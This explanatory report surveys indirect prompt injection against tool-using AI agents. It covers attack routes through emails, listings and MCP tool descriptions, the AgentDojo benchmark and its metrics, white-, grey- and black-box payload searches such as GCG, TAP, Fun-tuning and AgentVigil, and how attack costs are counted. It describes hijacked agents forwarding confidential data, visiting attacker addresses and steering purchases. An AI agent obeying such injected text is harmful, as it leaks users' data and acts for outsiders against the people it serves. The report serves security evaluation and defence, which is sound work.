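# Indirect prompt injection against tool-using AI agents: judging attack cost, payload fluency, access requirements and defence tests

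## How indirect prompt injection reaches an agent

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in material that an AI agent will fetch, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. The attacker does not alter the user's request and needs no account on the user's system. The attack is possible because the large language models at the core of these agents receive instructions and the material they read in the same input.

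In this report, an agent is a language model that calls external tools in a loop and reads each result before choosing its next action. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts it with a stateless model, which takes one input and produces one output, so filters on the input and output cover it. An agent keeps state over many steps and may have access to a browser, a file system or a payment service, so malicious text in what it reads can lead it to take a harmful action.

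### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An email assistant can use the same loop. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. Here it requests a tool that fetches the unread mail. The software runs the tool, adds the returned text (the tool output) to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message for the user and no further tool call.

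In Codex, each prompt contains the whole previous prompt, with new material added at the end. Anything that enters through a tool therefore stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls to answer one request.

Now suppose one of the unread messages comes from an attacker. Most of it looks like ordinary correspondence, but one passage asks the assistant to find a certain confidential message and forward it to an outside address. The whole email is the payload, meaning the text the attacker plants. The fetch tool returns it along with the other messages. On the next query, the model may ignore the passage and write the summary. It may instead respond with a tool call that searches the mailbox, and then with another that sends the result to the outside address.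 The software runs these calls as it ran the first one, since nothing in their form shows that they came from the attacker's instructions. The assistant can then finish the summary, and the user may not notice anything wrong.

The attacker in this case needed an email address to write to, and an assistant whose tools include sending mail.

### Why the model can mistake data for instructions

Before a model can process a conversation, software has to turn it into tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which the model operates. A chat template joins the parts of the conversation into one sequence, placing short markers around each part to show whether it is a system prompt, a user's request or tool output. As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, only these markers distinguish the parts. The architecture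 has no separate input channel for untrusted text, so an email from a stranger goes through the same computation as the user's request.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has largely been solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which is data, so the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent fix because they do not separate data from instructions internally and only predict the next token. On this view, prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and designers should plan for a model that outsiders can confuse.

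A model can treat retrieved text as instructions even when no attacker is involved. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his weblog, Willison (2025) describes a demonstration chatbot that a developer built on the documentation for Willison's own software. When somebody asked it for the meaning of life, it answered in the voice of a witty gerbil. The search step had retrieved a passage of the documentation with a sample command telling a model to play a witty gerbil, and the chatbot's model followed it.

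Developers try to teach models the difference by training them on a ranking of roles, in which system prompts outrank users and tool output has no authority to command. The training has an effect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) hid an ordinary injected command in a web page and asked agents to summarise the page. Five of the six models followed the command in at most 2% of attempts, and the sixth in 26%. It is disputed whether such models have learned to tell where a text comes from or only to recognise familiar attacks. Recognising familiar attacks would offer little protection against new ones.

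Ye and colleagues studied how models internally represent the role of a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different roles, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on that activity. The researchers then applied it to real users' messages that they had relabelled as tool output. If the markers determined how the model represented a message's role, the classifier should have reported tool output almost every time. Instead, it assigned a probability of 76–88% to the user role and never more than 20% to tool output, which shows that the models represented text that sounded like a user as user text despite its label.

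This internal confusion was also associated with successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same while its context varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internals represented the command least strongly as a user's, and 70% of the time when they did so most strongly. The probing covered only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) cites consistent behavioural evidence from a 2025 study by Zverev and colleagues, which found that current models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

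### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Writers often use the terms direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking loosely, and the confusion causes practical problems. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker's words arrive through a tool. Jailbreaking aims to get past a model's safety training and obtain content that the developer has forbidden, and the jailbreaker is usually the user.

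Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, counts an attack as prompt injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text. He therefore warns buyers that a detector trained on jailbreaking attempts may block a request for a napalm recipe but pass an email that asks for the latest sales figures. Forwarding sales figures is normal for an assistant, and is harmful in this case only because of who asked.

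Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Many chat products put their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and Hofer and colleagues used two jailbreaking methods against agents. But success rates from jailbreaking studies don't predict how an agent will respond to instructions injected into its inbox, because a jailbreak only has to make the model produce forbidden text, while an attack on an agent generally has to cause a particular tool call with the right arguments, sometimes several in a row.

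### Origin of the idea

Researchers and hobbyists were already discussing prompt injection in 2022, but they assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*. Companies had begun to connect language models to search engines and email, and Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, which lets an outsider influence a model remotely. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built around GPT-4. In one case, the Bing sidebar in a web browser followed instructions on the open page that the reader could not see.

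Greshake and colleagues also listed the ways a payload can arrive. An attacker can leave it on a public page or in a code repository and wait for an agent to retrieve it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. A short first payload can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. They observed that these attacks take less technical skill and money than most attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it does.

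### AgentDojo

Measuring how often these attacks succeed requires a task for the agent, a goal for the attacker, and a reliable way to check whether each was achieved. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment with all three, and much of the later research uses it. It simulates four workplaces. Each has a set of tools and invented data, such as an inbox, a calendar or a list of bank transactions, which the tools can read and change.

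| Workplace | What the agent handles | Tools | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud drive | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

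A user task is a request that a real user might make, such as counting the appointments on a given day, and can require up to 18 tool calls. An attacker task is a goal such as emailing a security code to an outsider. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker task from the same workplace, which gave 629 cases in the first version. Hofer and colleagues put the current number at over 900.

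In AgentDojo, the payload goes into a marked slot in the simulated data, such as the body of an email, where a stranger could plausibly write. Each user task comes with a known correct sequence of tool calls, so the tester can choose a slot that the agent will read. AgentDojo results therefore measure what happens once a payload is in front of the agent, not how likely a real attacker is to get it there.

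After each run, short programs check the simulated world for the result the attacker wanted, such as a transfer to a certain account. Some earlier test environments used a second language model to judge the outcome. That is easier to scale up, but Debenedetti and colleagues noted that a payload that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo's 2024 scores are for models that have long since been replaced, but the environment is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through its four workplaces, and *StepGuard* (2026) used it to test a guard model that checks each tool call before it runs. *StepGuard* also used a newer environment, AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful and the agent should follow them. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others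 to add attacks to AgentDojo, since a fixed set of payloads provides weak evidence about an attacker who adapts.

### Attack success rate and utility

Attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. AgentDojo measures utility both with no attack present (benign utility) and with payloads in place (utility under attack). A run counts towards utility under attack only if the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects.

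A hypothetical test pairs each of 10 user tasks with each of 5 attacker tasks, making 50 pairs. With no payloads, the agent completes 8 of the 10 user tasks, a benign utility of 80%. The tester then plants the payloads and runs each pair once. In 6 runs the agent does what the attacker wanted, so the attack success rate is 6/50, or 12%. In 35 runs it completes the user's task without doing the attacker's, so utility under attack is 70%. In the remaining 9 runs it completes neither task, perhaps because it stopped early or lost track of the task. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work would count those 9 runs as successes too.

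Neither number means much alone. For example, an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. Hofer and colleagues saw a milder form of this in two small open models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Gemma resisted attacks better but completed fewer user tasks when there was no attack. They suspect it resisted partly because it couldn't carry out complicated instructions, including the attacker's. An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of work. In their runs, an undisguised one-line instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack and about 20% in Banking, but almost never in Workspace or Travel.

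A check that looks for a forbidden transfer or email will miss some harmful injections. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which a seller planted text alongside its own product listing. The seller had no access to the user's data, and every action the agent took stayed within its permissions. The agent, running on GPT-5, recommended the product and used what it knew about the user to justify the choice. In one of three test settings, the share of simulated users who accepted the product rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points.

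### Three questions to ask of an attack

Two published attacks can have the same success rate but pose quite different dangers. Hofer and colleagues tested one method that computes its payload from the model's weights and another that only sends queries and reads the replies. The first tends to surround the attacker's request with disconnected fragments, while the second produces readable, authoritative-sounding prose.

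The first question about an attack claim is what access the attack requires, from full possession of the model's weights to the ability to send an email, because the answer determines which systems are exposed and to whom. The second is how much computing time, how many queries and how much human effort it takes. An attack that takes a day of computation for each victim suits a different attacker from one that takes a minute and works on everybody. The last question is how naturally the payload reads, since a filter, or a person glancing at the inbox, is much more likely to notice gibberish than a polite request.

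## Establishing what access an attack needs

In attack papers, "black-box" usually means only that the attacker cannot see inside the model. The term doesn't specify whether the attacker knew what the user would ask for, or could put text where the agent would read it. An attack claim depends on all three conditions. Hofer and colleagues, for example, treat access to the model and knowledge of the task as independent, and assume that the attacker can write to something the agent retrieves.

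### Access to the model

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. With them, the attacker can compute the probability of any given response, as well as a gradient, which estimates how that probability would change if the input changed slightly. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma has this access, but outsiders do not have it for GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

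With grey-box access, the attacker can query the model and receive numerical data along with the text, such as the probability the model gave to each token. With black-box access, queries return only the final output. A transfer attack requires no access to the target during preparation, because the attacker develops the payload on another model.

Researchers define black-box and grey-box access differently. *PIArena* (2026), which describes a platform for testing injection attacks and defences, lists a jailbreaking method by Andriushchenko and colleagues as black-box because it needs only a public interface. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) classes the same method as grey-box because it uses token probabilities. The grey-box label is more useful to a defender because vendors can stop returning those probabilities, and several have already removed or limited them.

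A minority of published attacks need the model's weights. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 37 attack papers, of which 14 automate the search for a payload. Six of those 14 need the weights, and the other eight rely on querying the model.

### Knowledge of the task and the tools

Hofer and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. The first kind knows the user's exact request and the data around it, including file names and email addresses, and tailors a payload to that case. The second knows only the kind of work the agent does and prepares a universal payload, meant to succeed across many tasks. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant is usually the second kind, since they can't know what its owner will ask.

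Both attackers know which tools the agent has and how its prompts are laid out. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. It is realistic for a popular product that anybody can sign up for, but more generous to the attacker when the target is a company's in-house agent.

### A place to write

The attacker also has to get the payload into something the agent reads. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists three routes for an outsider: publishing content openly, contributing it through a legitimate account on a platform that requires one, and influencing upstream material that a user or tool later retrieves. It also distinguishes the source from the medium that carries it. For example, an attacker whose web page appears in search results controls the page and does not need to break into the search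 engine.

Some of these routes are open to more attackers than others. Almost anybody can post a product review or send an email, while editing an internal company document usually requires an insider or a stolen account. Most real attackers may therefore be unable to carry out an attack that worked through a shared drive in a test environment.

In some attacks, the attacker controls the tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and anyone can operate an MCP server. A malicious operator can put instructions in a tool's name, its description or the notes on its inputs, which *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) calls tool poisoning. The description enters the model's input when the tool is registered, so the instructions arrive before the agent has fetched anything. According to *MCP-ITP* (2026), injections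 written for tool results work much less well when an attacker moves them into descriptions. A success rate measured with poisoned emails, which reach the agent as tool results, therefore doesn't show how well tool poisoning works.

The main difficulty for the operator of a malicious MCP server is getting users to connect to it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP does not tie a tool's description to a fixed version, so an operator can pass an audit and change the tool later. Chu notes that a malicious server looks the same to the agent as a legitimate one.

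A seller on someone else's platform has less control than a server operator, but that can still be enough for an attack. In the product-listing attack from *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang and colleagues fixed the seller's text in advance and did not tailor it to any user. Acceptance of the product still rose in all 18 combinations of test setting and simulated user model, by an average of 33.7 percentage points in the least affected setting. The product was always compatible with the user's core requirements, so the experiment tested steering between plausible options rather than selling something useless.

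### Two ways of searching for a payload

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known white-box method. Zou and colleagues published it in 2023 as a way to jailbreak models. It searches for tokens to place around the attacker's request that make a chosen response more probable, such as a statement that the agent will do as asked. It uses the gradient to identify promising replacement tokens, but the gradient is only a rough guide because it describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a larger one.

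Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a black-box method that uses a language model to write candidate payloads and revise them based on the target's responses. A separate model scores the attempts so that TAP can drop weak ones and develop stronger ones. TAP searches over pretexts and phrasings, while GCG searches over individual tokens.

### Success rates for GCG and TAP

Hofer and colleagues built 80 task pairs by combining five user tasks with four attacker tasks in each of AgentDojo's four environments. They ran four independent searches for each pair, or for each universal payload, and tried every resulting payload six times. The targets were GPT-5 and two open models with about four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. GPT-5 also served as the attacker model in the main TAP runs. They could not run TAP on Gemma3-4B because the available serving software did not support its tool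 calls.

On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of runs with tailored payloads and 45.2% with universal ones. GCG succeeded in only 23.0% and 24.1%, respectively, even though it uses the model's weights. Tailored TAP payloads reached about 67% in Slack, but in Workspace universal GCG payloads did as well as TAP or better.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in 4.5% of runs with tailored payloads and 4.7% with universal ones. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details before acting, which stops an attack that relies on the agent working unattended. But these averages understate what a persistent attacker could do, because over the four attempts, universal payloads succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs and tailored payloads on about 14%.

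Attacks written without knowing the user's exact task were, on average, almost as effective as those written with that knowledge. Hofer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the agent's input already contains the tool names and data the attack needs, so the payload only has to redirect the agent to them. Knowing the kind of work may matter more. They developed the universal payloads on 18 sample pairs from Workspace, Banking and Slack, and held out Travel for testing. In Travel, TAP's payloads lost little of their effect on Qwen3-4B but failed completely on GPT-5. The GPT-5 result comes from only 20 task pairs and a handful of payloads, and the model resisted most attacks anyway.

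### The strength of the attacking model

TAP's results depend heavily on which model writes the payloads. Hofer and colleagues repeated the TAP runs with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker and kept everything else the same.

| Target and type of payload | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tailored | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, tailored | 2.8% | 4.5% |
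| GPT-5, universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker model helped a little with tailored payloads and a great deal with universal ones. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, universal TAP did worse on Qwen3-4B than universal GCG, which had reached 24.1%. So for universal payloads, the black-box method (TAP) beats the white-box one (GCG) only if the attacker has a capable model to write them.

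The attacking model's safety training also affects the result. GPT-5-mini often refused to write attacks, and sometimes its payload included a warning not to trust it. About 47% of its outcomes were empty or refusals before Hofer and colleagues adjusted their set-up, and about 23% were afterwards. A low success rate in a black-box study can therefore result from the attacking model's refusals, which makes it weaker evidence that the target resists attacks.

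A black-box result also goes out of date quickly because stronger attacking models keep appearing. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from its standard interface on 11 December 2026, so most researchers who want to check these figures will need other models as both attacker and target.

### Transfer between models

Attackers without the target's weights can still use GCG if payloads prepared on an open model also work on the target. Hofer and colleagues tested payloads that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B on seven other models, without changing them. They used 20 task pairs and kept only cases where the payload had worked on Qwen3-4B, so the starting rates here are higher than in the main experiment.

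| Model receiving the payload | Tailored payloads | Universal payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where GCG prepared them) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Universal payloads kept about three-quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, which has over fifty times as many parameters as the Qwen model they were developed on, and tailored payloads kept about two-fifths. An agent built on a large open model is therefore exposed to attackers who have only worked on smaller models from the same family. The payloads mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family.

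All of these payloads came from a single small model. Hofer and colleagues note that preparing payloads on several models at once might make them transfer better. They did not repeat this experiment with TAP payloads, so the table provides little evidence of how well readable attacks transfer.

### Fun-tuning and the leaked signal

Vendors that keep their weights private often let developers fine-tune a model, which means training a customised version on their own examples. The service reports a training loss, a number that falls as the model assigns higher probability to the desired answers. Labunets and colleagues recognised that an outsider could also use this number to judge how close a closed model was to giving a response the outsider had chosen. They confirmed that the loss Google reported for its Gemini models tracked the models' token probabilities, then used it to guide an automated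 search for payloads.

They tested the attack on 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests from Meta. Each example hides an instruction in material, such as a web page or a piece of code, that the model has to summarise or explain. The model had no tools to call, so an attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted without revealing the interference. The attacker knew the exact request and the document around the payload.

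The original handwritten injections succeeded 27.5% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 42.5% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. A search guided by the leaked losses raised these rates to 65.3% and 82.0%. To measure how much the leak contributed, Labunets and colleagues ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses, and it reached 43.8% and 61.3%. The leak therefore added about 21 percentage points on each model, and the rest of the gain came from trying many variations.

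These payloads also worked on other Gemini models, but not always because of the leak. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, payloads prepared on 1.5 Flash succeeded 89.0% of the time when the real losses guided the search and 85.5% of the time when random numbers guided it.

Google's own earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 had found lower success rates, of 0–9%, for an automated search with internal access and 15 million queries. Google sought universal payloads that would make the model disclose sensitive information, whereas Labunets and colleagues tailored each payload to one example. That difference in what the attacker knew may explain part of the gap, although Hofer and colleagues later found that universal payloads did no worse in their own tests.

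Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google limited the training settings the attack relied on and began processing examples in groups so that an outsider could no longer match a reported loss to a single input. A month later, it retired the last model that customers could fine-tune through the Gemini API, the interface used in the study. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in November 2025, confirms that no model in the API supports fine-tuning. The 65% and 82% figures therefore describe old models and an attack route that Google has closed.

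Google's enterprise platform still offers fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Tuning API* documentation uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. Labunets and colleagues did not run their attack there, so their results don't show whether that service leaks a signal an attacker could use. OpenAI tightened one of its training limits around January 2025, before the researchers had reported anything to it. Since May 2026 it has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to the service, and it will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. It has not given security as the reason.

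Any number a provider returns that measures how close a model is to a chosen output can guide an attack, even if the number exists for another purpose. Honest developers use the same number to see whether their training is working, so removing it would make their work harder. Someone judging a grey-box claim can check whether the vendor still returns the signal the attack relied on.

### AgentVigil and success-or-failure feedback

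*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with much less access. This attacker uses the agent as an ordinary customer would, tries payloads on tasks like those of real users, and learns only whether each attempt worked. An attacker who wants an agent to send out private data, for instance, can check whether the data arrived. The attacker can also write to places open to outsiders, such as product reviews, emails or calendar entries.

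AgentVigil adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that repeatedly alters inputs and builds on the most promising ones. It uses a helper language model to rewrite known injection templates. On AgentDojo, with an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini, handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of tasks. AgentVigil's starting templates reached 63%, and its search raised this to 71%. On VWA-adv, which tests web-browsing agents, the corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 36%, 54% and 70%. Much of the improvement therefore came from good starting templates, which an attacker can collect without querying the target.

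The payloads still worked on tasks that the search had not used, with 65% success on o3-mini. Wang, Siu and colleagues counted a task as a success if any of five payloads worked, so this rate is not comparable with the averages from Hofer and colleagues.

Payloads did not transfer more reliably between models from the same company. Those developed on OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on 19% of new AgentDojo tasks when the agent ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compared with 25% for handwritten attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 4% and 8%. In the web tests, however, payloads developed on GPT-4o succeeded on 67% of tasks with an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2 Flash, compared with 50% for handwritten attacks. The sharp boundary between model families that Hofer and colleagues found for GCG may not apply to payloads in ordinary language.

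Wang, Siu and colleagues also set up a local copy of an online shop and posted a payload as a product review from a regular customer account. A shopping agent that read the reviews followed the payload's instructions and visited a web address the attacker had chosen.

### Whether gradients give an advantage

*FlashRT* (2026) argues that an attacker with the model's weights can be expected to do best, because gradients or raw output scores may allow a more effective search than text replies alone. In one sense more access can never hurt, because someone who holds the weights can also run every black-box method. The practical question is whether using gradients improves on those methods.

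Hofer and colleagues tested this with a version of GCG that differed only in proposing replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient. On Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded in about 33% of runs in the Slack and Workspace tasks, and the gradient version in about 25%. They concluded that the effect of changing tokens is probably too irregular for the gradient to be a good guide. They also cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which found gradient methods the least effective of several approaches on AgentDojo. Tramèr is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

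The random version changed only the proposals, and it still used the model's output probabilities to choose among them. The Fun-tuning experiment removed that kind of signal instead, and success fell by about 21 points. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a numerical score for each attempt is valuable and that the gradient adds little to it.

This result may not generalise to all gradient methods. The direct comparison used a four-billion-parameter model and limited computing time, and Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's weak results to unstable searches under reasonable budgets. They adapted GCG from its 2023 form, and *FlashRT* describes several later improvements, including work in which AI coding agents refine GCG-based attacks automatically. TAP also used GPT-5, a far more capable model than the target, to write its payloads, while GCG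 had no such help.

Black-box searches have repeatedly succeeded against closed models, so keeping the weights secret does not protect a model. There is too little evidence to conclude that gradients are useless, particularly when the attacker has a larger budget or the target is an open model, whose weights anyone can download. A defence for an agent built on an open model should still be tested against white-box attacks.

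The table below lists what each attack requires. "Outside content" means something a stranger could plausibly write, such as an email, a review or a web page.

| Attack | Access to the target model | Knowledge of the task and tools | What the attacker must be able to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, tailored (Hofer and colleagues) | White-box | Exact request, data and tools | Outside content |
| GCG, universal (Hofer and colleagues) | White-box | Sample tasks and tools | Outside content |
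| GCG, transferred (Hofer and colleagues) | None; needs the weights of another model | As for the original GCG payload | Outside content |
| TAP, tailored (Hofer and colleagues) | Black-box | Exact request, data and tools | Outside content |
| TAP, universal (Hofer and colleagues) | Black-box | Sample tasks and tools | Outside content |
| Fun-tuning (Labunets and colleagues) | Grey-box, through the training loss | Exact request and surrounding document; no tools involved | Outside content, including comments in code |
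| AgentVigil (Wang, Siu and colleagues) | Black-box, with only success or failure visible | Tasks similar to the user's | Outside content |
| Product listing (Wang and colleagues) | No weights or numerical signal; text fixed in advance | Own product; nothing about the user | Own listing |
| Tool poisoning (*MCP-ITP*) | Depends on how the attacker prepares the text | Own tool; knowledge of the user's task varies | Description of a tool that the user has connected |

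## Counting what an attack costs

An attacker with the required access still has to spend money, computing time and effort on the attack. Published figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of this work. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a cost of $0.0223, which covers only the writing of payloads by GPT-5.6-Terra, measured over forty starting examples. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports a cost of over $100 for about 10,000 queries to an agent running on GPT-5, which is roughly what it can take to train an attacking model. Neither figure includes delivering the payload to a victim's agent.

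### What a cost claim should cover

A complete cost claim covers five items.

| Item | What it includes | Does a universal payload spread it over many targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Model queries | Calls to the target and to any models that write or score payloads | Yes |
| Computing time | GPU time for the search and for any training beforehand | Yes |
| Human effort | Setting up and tuning the software, writing or editing payloads | Yes |
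| Placing the text | Sending an email, opening an account, getting users to connect to a server | Only if many agents read the same text |
| Getting it retrieved | Making the agent's own search return the text | Usually not, because it depends on what each user asks |

Queries, computing time and human effort go mostly into preparing the payload, so an attacker who can reuse it does this work only once. If preparation costs $10, that is $10 per target for a payload that works on one inbox, but one cent per target for a payload that works on 1,000. The attacker still has to send an email to each inbox, and each agent still has to read it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, treated universal payloads as the most concerning case because they cost so little per target.

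Querying a live product also risks detection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AutoPI* that every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker. Laboratory studies rarely count this risk, which has no obvious monetary value. Shi and colleagues, for instance, assumed that neither monitoring nor query rate limits would hold the attacker back.

### Run times for tailored and universal payloads

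Hofer and colleagues reported how long their searches took, which shows when a universal payload becomes worth preparing. TAP, the black-box method, took about 0.6 hours per run for a tailored payload and 2.4 hours for a universal one. GCG, the white-box method, took about 1.5 hours for a tailored payload and 21.9 hours for a universal one on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. The increase is larger for GCG because it has to work through all 18 sample task pairs, while the TAP software tests a candidate on many tasks in parallel.

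One universal TAP payload therefore takes as long to prepare as four tailored ones, and one universal GCG payload as long as about 15. An attacker with more targets than that saves time by using the universal payload, which succeeded about as often in these experiments. Tailored runs for all 80 task pairs would take 48 hours with TAP and 120 with GCG, compared with 2.4 and 21.9 hours for a single universal run.

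Hofer and colleagues ran every search four times, so their actual totals were about four times higher. Universal TAP, for example, took all four searches, or nearly ten hours at the average run time, to succeed on 30% of task pairs against GPT-5. The hours also exclude the fees for the models that wrote and scored TAP's payloads.

### Costs on an undefended Gemini model

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured attacks on a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences against prompt injection. The payload arrived in an email or a calendar entry and had to make the agent send out a passport number, social security number or password reset token from the user's conversation. The attacker did not know the conversation in advance, so the researchers tested each payload on 500 conversations they had not used to find it.

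They compared TAP with two grey-box methods. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes payloads and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to a payload and keeps those that make the desired response more likely. The table gives the range for each method across 12 settings, which combined the three kinds of private detail with two tools and two text formats.

| Method | Access | Queries needed to find the best payload | Success rate of that payload |
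|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Black-box | 1,080–4,860 | 12.4–100% |
| Actor-Critic | Grey-box | 270–23,760 | 12.0–99.4% |
| Beam Search | Grey-box | 12,519–250,375 | 10.0–98.6% |

Shi and colleagues put the attacker's cost for a highly successful payload at less than $10. TAP exceeded 70% success in 11 of the 12 settings. Longer searches did not reliably produce better payloads. The longest search, a Beam Search of 250,375 queries, found a payload that worked 10% of the time, while TAP reached 99.6% success in the same setting with 1,080 queries.

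These counts understate the effort a real attack would take. They stop at the query that produced the best payload, but a real attacker might keep searching without knowing they had already found it. They include queries to the target but not calls to the models that wrote and criticised payloads. Shi and colleagues also assumed that the agent would always retrieve the payload, and they tested the model without the guardrails used in Google's public products.

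### Costs on newer models

Google has since moved on from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 4, so the $10 figure is a poor guide to the price of attacking a current system. In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published a more recent comparison of four automated attack methods, including their own, on the open model Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They gave each method the same amount of computing rather than the same number of attempts, because an attempt can take far more computing with one method than with another.

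Including training, one AutoPI attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 for the other three methods. But with equal compute on AgentDojo and Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI's strongest strategy had the second-highest success rate, behind a method that requires training.

Training is easy to leave out of a cost claim. Two of the three rival methods need training before they can attack, while AutoPI does not. The amount training adds to each attempt depends on how many attempts the attacker makes with the trained system. For example, if training took 50 GPU-hours, it would add 18 GPU-seconds to each of 10,000 attempts, but only 0.18 GPU-seconds to each of a million.

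AutoPI tailors its payloads to a single task, so its cost applies only to that task. A figure in GPU-seconds also understates what an outside attacker would spend, because it leaves out the fees for Claude Haiku 5.5, which they can reach only through a paid service.

### Why queries, GPU hours and dollars do not convert

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites GCG as an example of an expensive attack. GCG's original settings were 500 steps with 512 candidates tested at each step, or 256,000 evaluations to find one short string. TAP needed between 1,080 and 4,860 queries on Gemini 2.0, so the GCG count is about 53 to 237 times higher.

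The difference in cost is much smaller than this ratio suggests. A GCG evaluation only computes how probable one fixed response is, and a GPU can do this for many candidates at once without generating any text. A TAP query makes the target write a response, and a test of a complete agent may require several model calls. An attacker using TAP must also run the model that writes the payloads. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 204,800 evaluations, yet a run for a tailored payload took only 2.5 times as long as a TAP run.

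The two counts also cover different tasks. The GCG count is for a search on a single prompt, while Shi and colleagues tested each candidate payload on a batch of 25 to 50 conversations so that it would work on many users. At that batch size, 1,080 to 4,860 queries are enough to test between about 20 and 200 candidates.

Researchers sometimes use "query" in different senses, even within one paper. Shi and colleagues say that a simpler search, which made small random changes to a payload's spelling, ran for 100 queries. But at each of the 100 steps they measured success on 1,000 training conversations and 500 others, which would come to 150,000 model calls.

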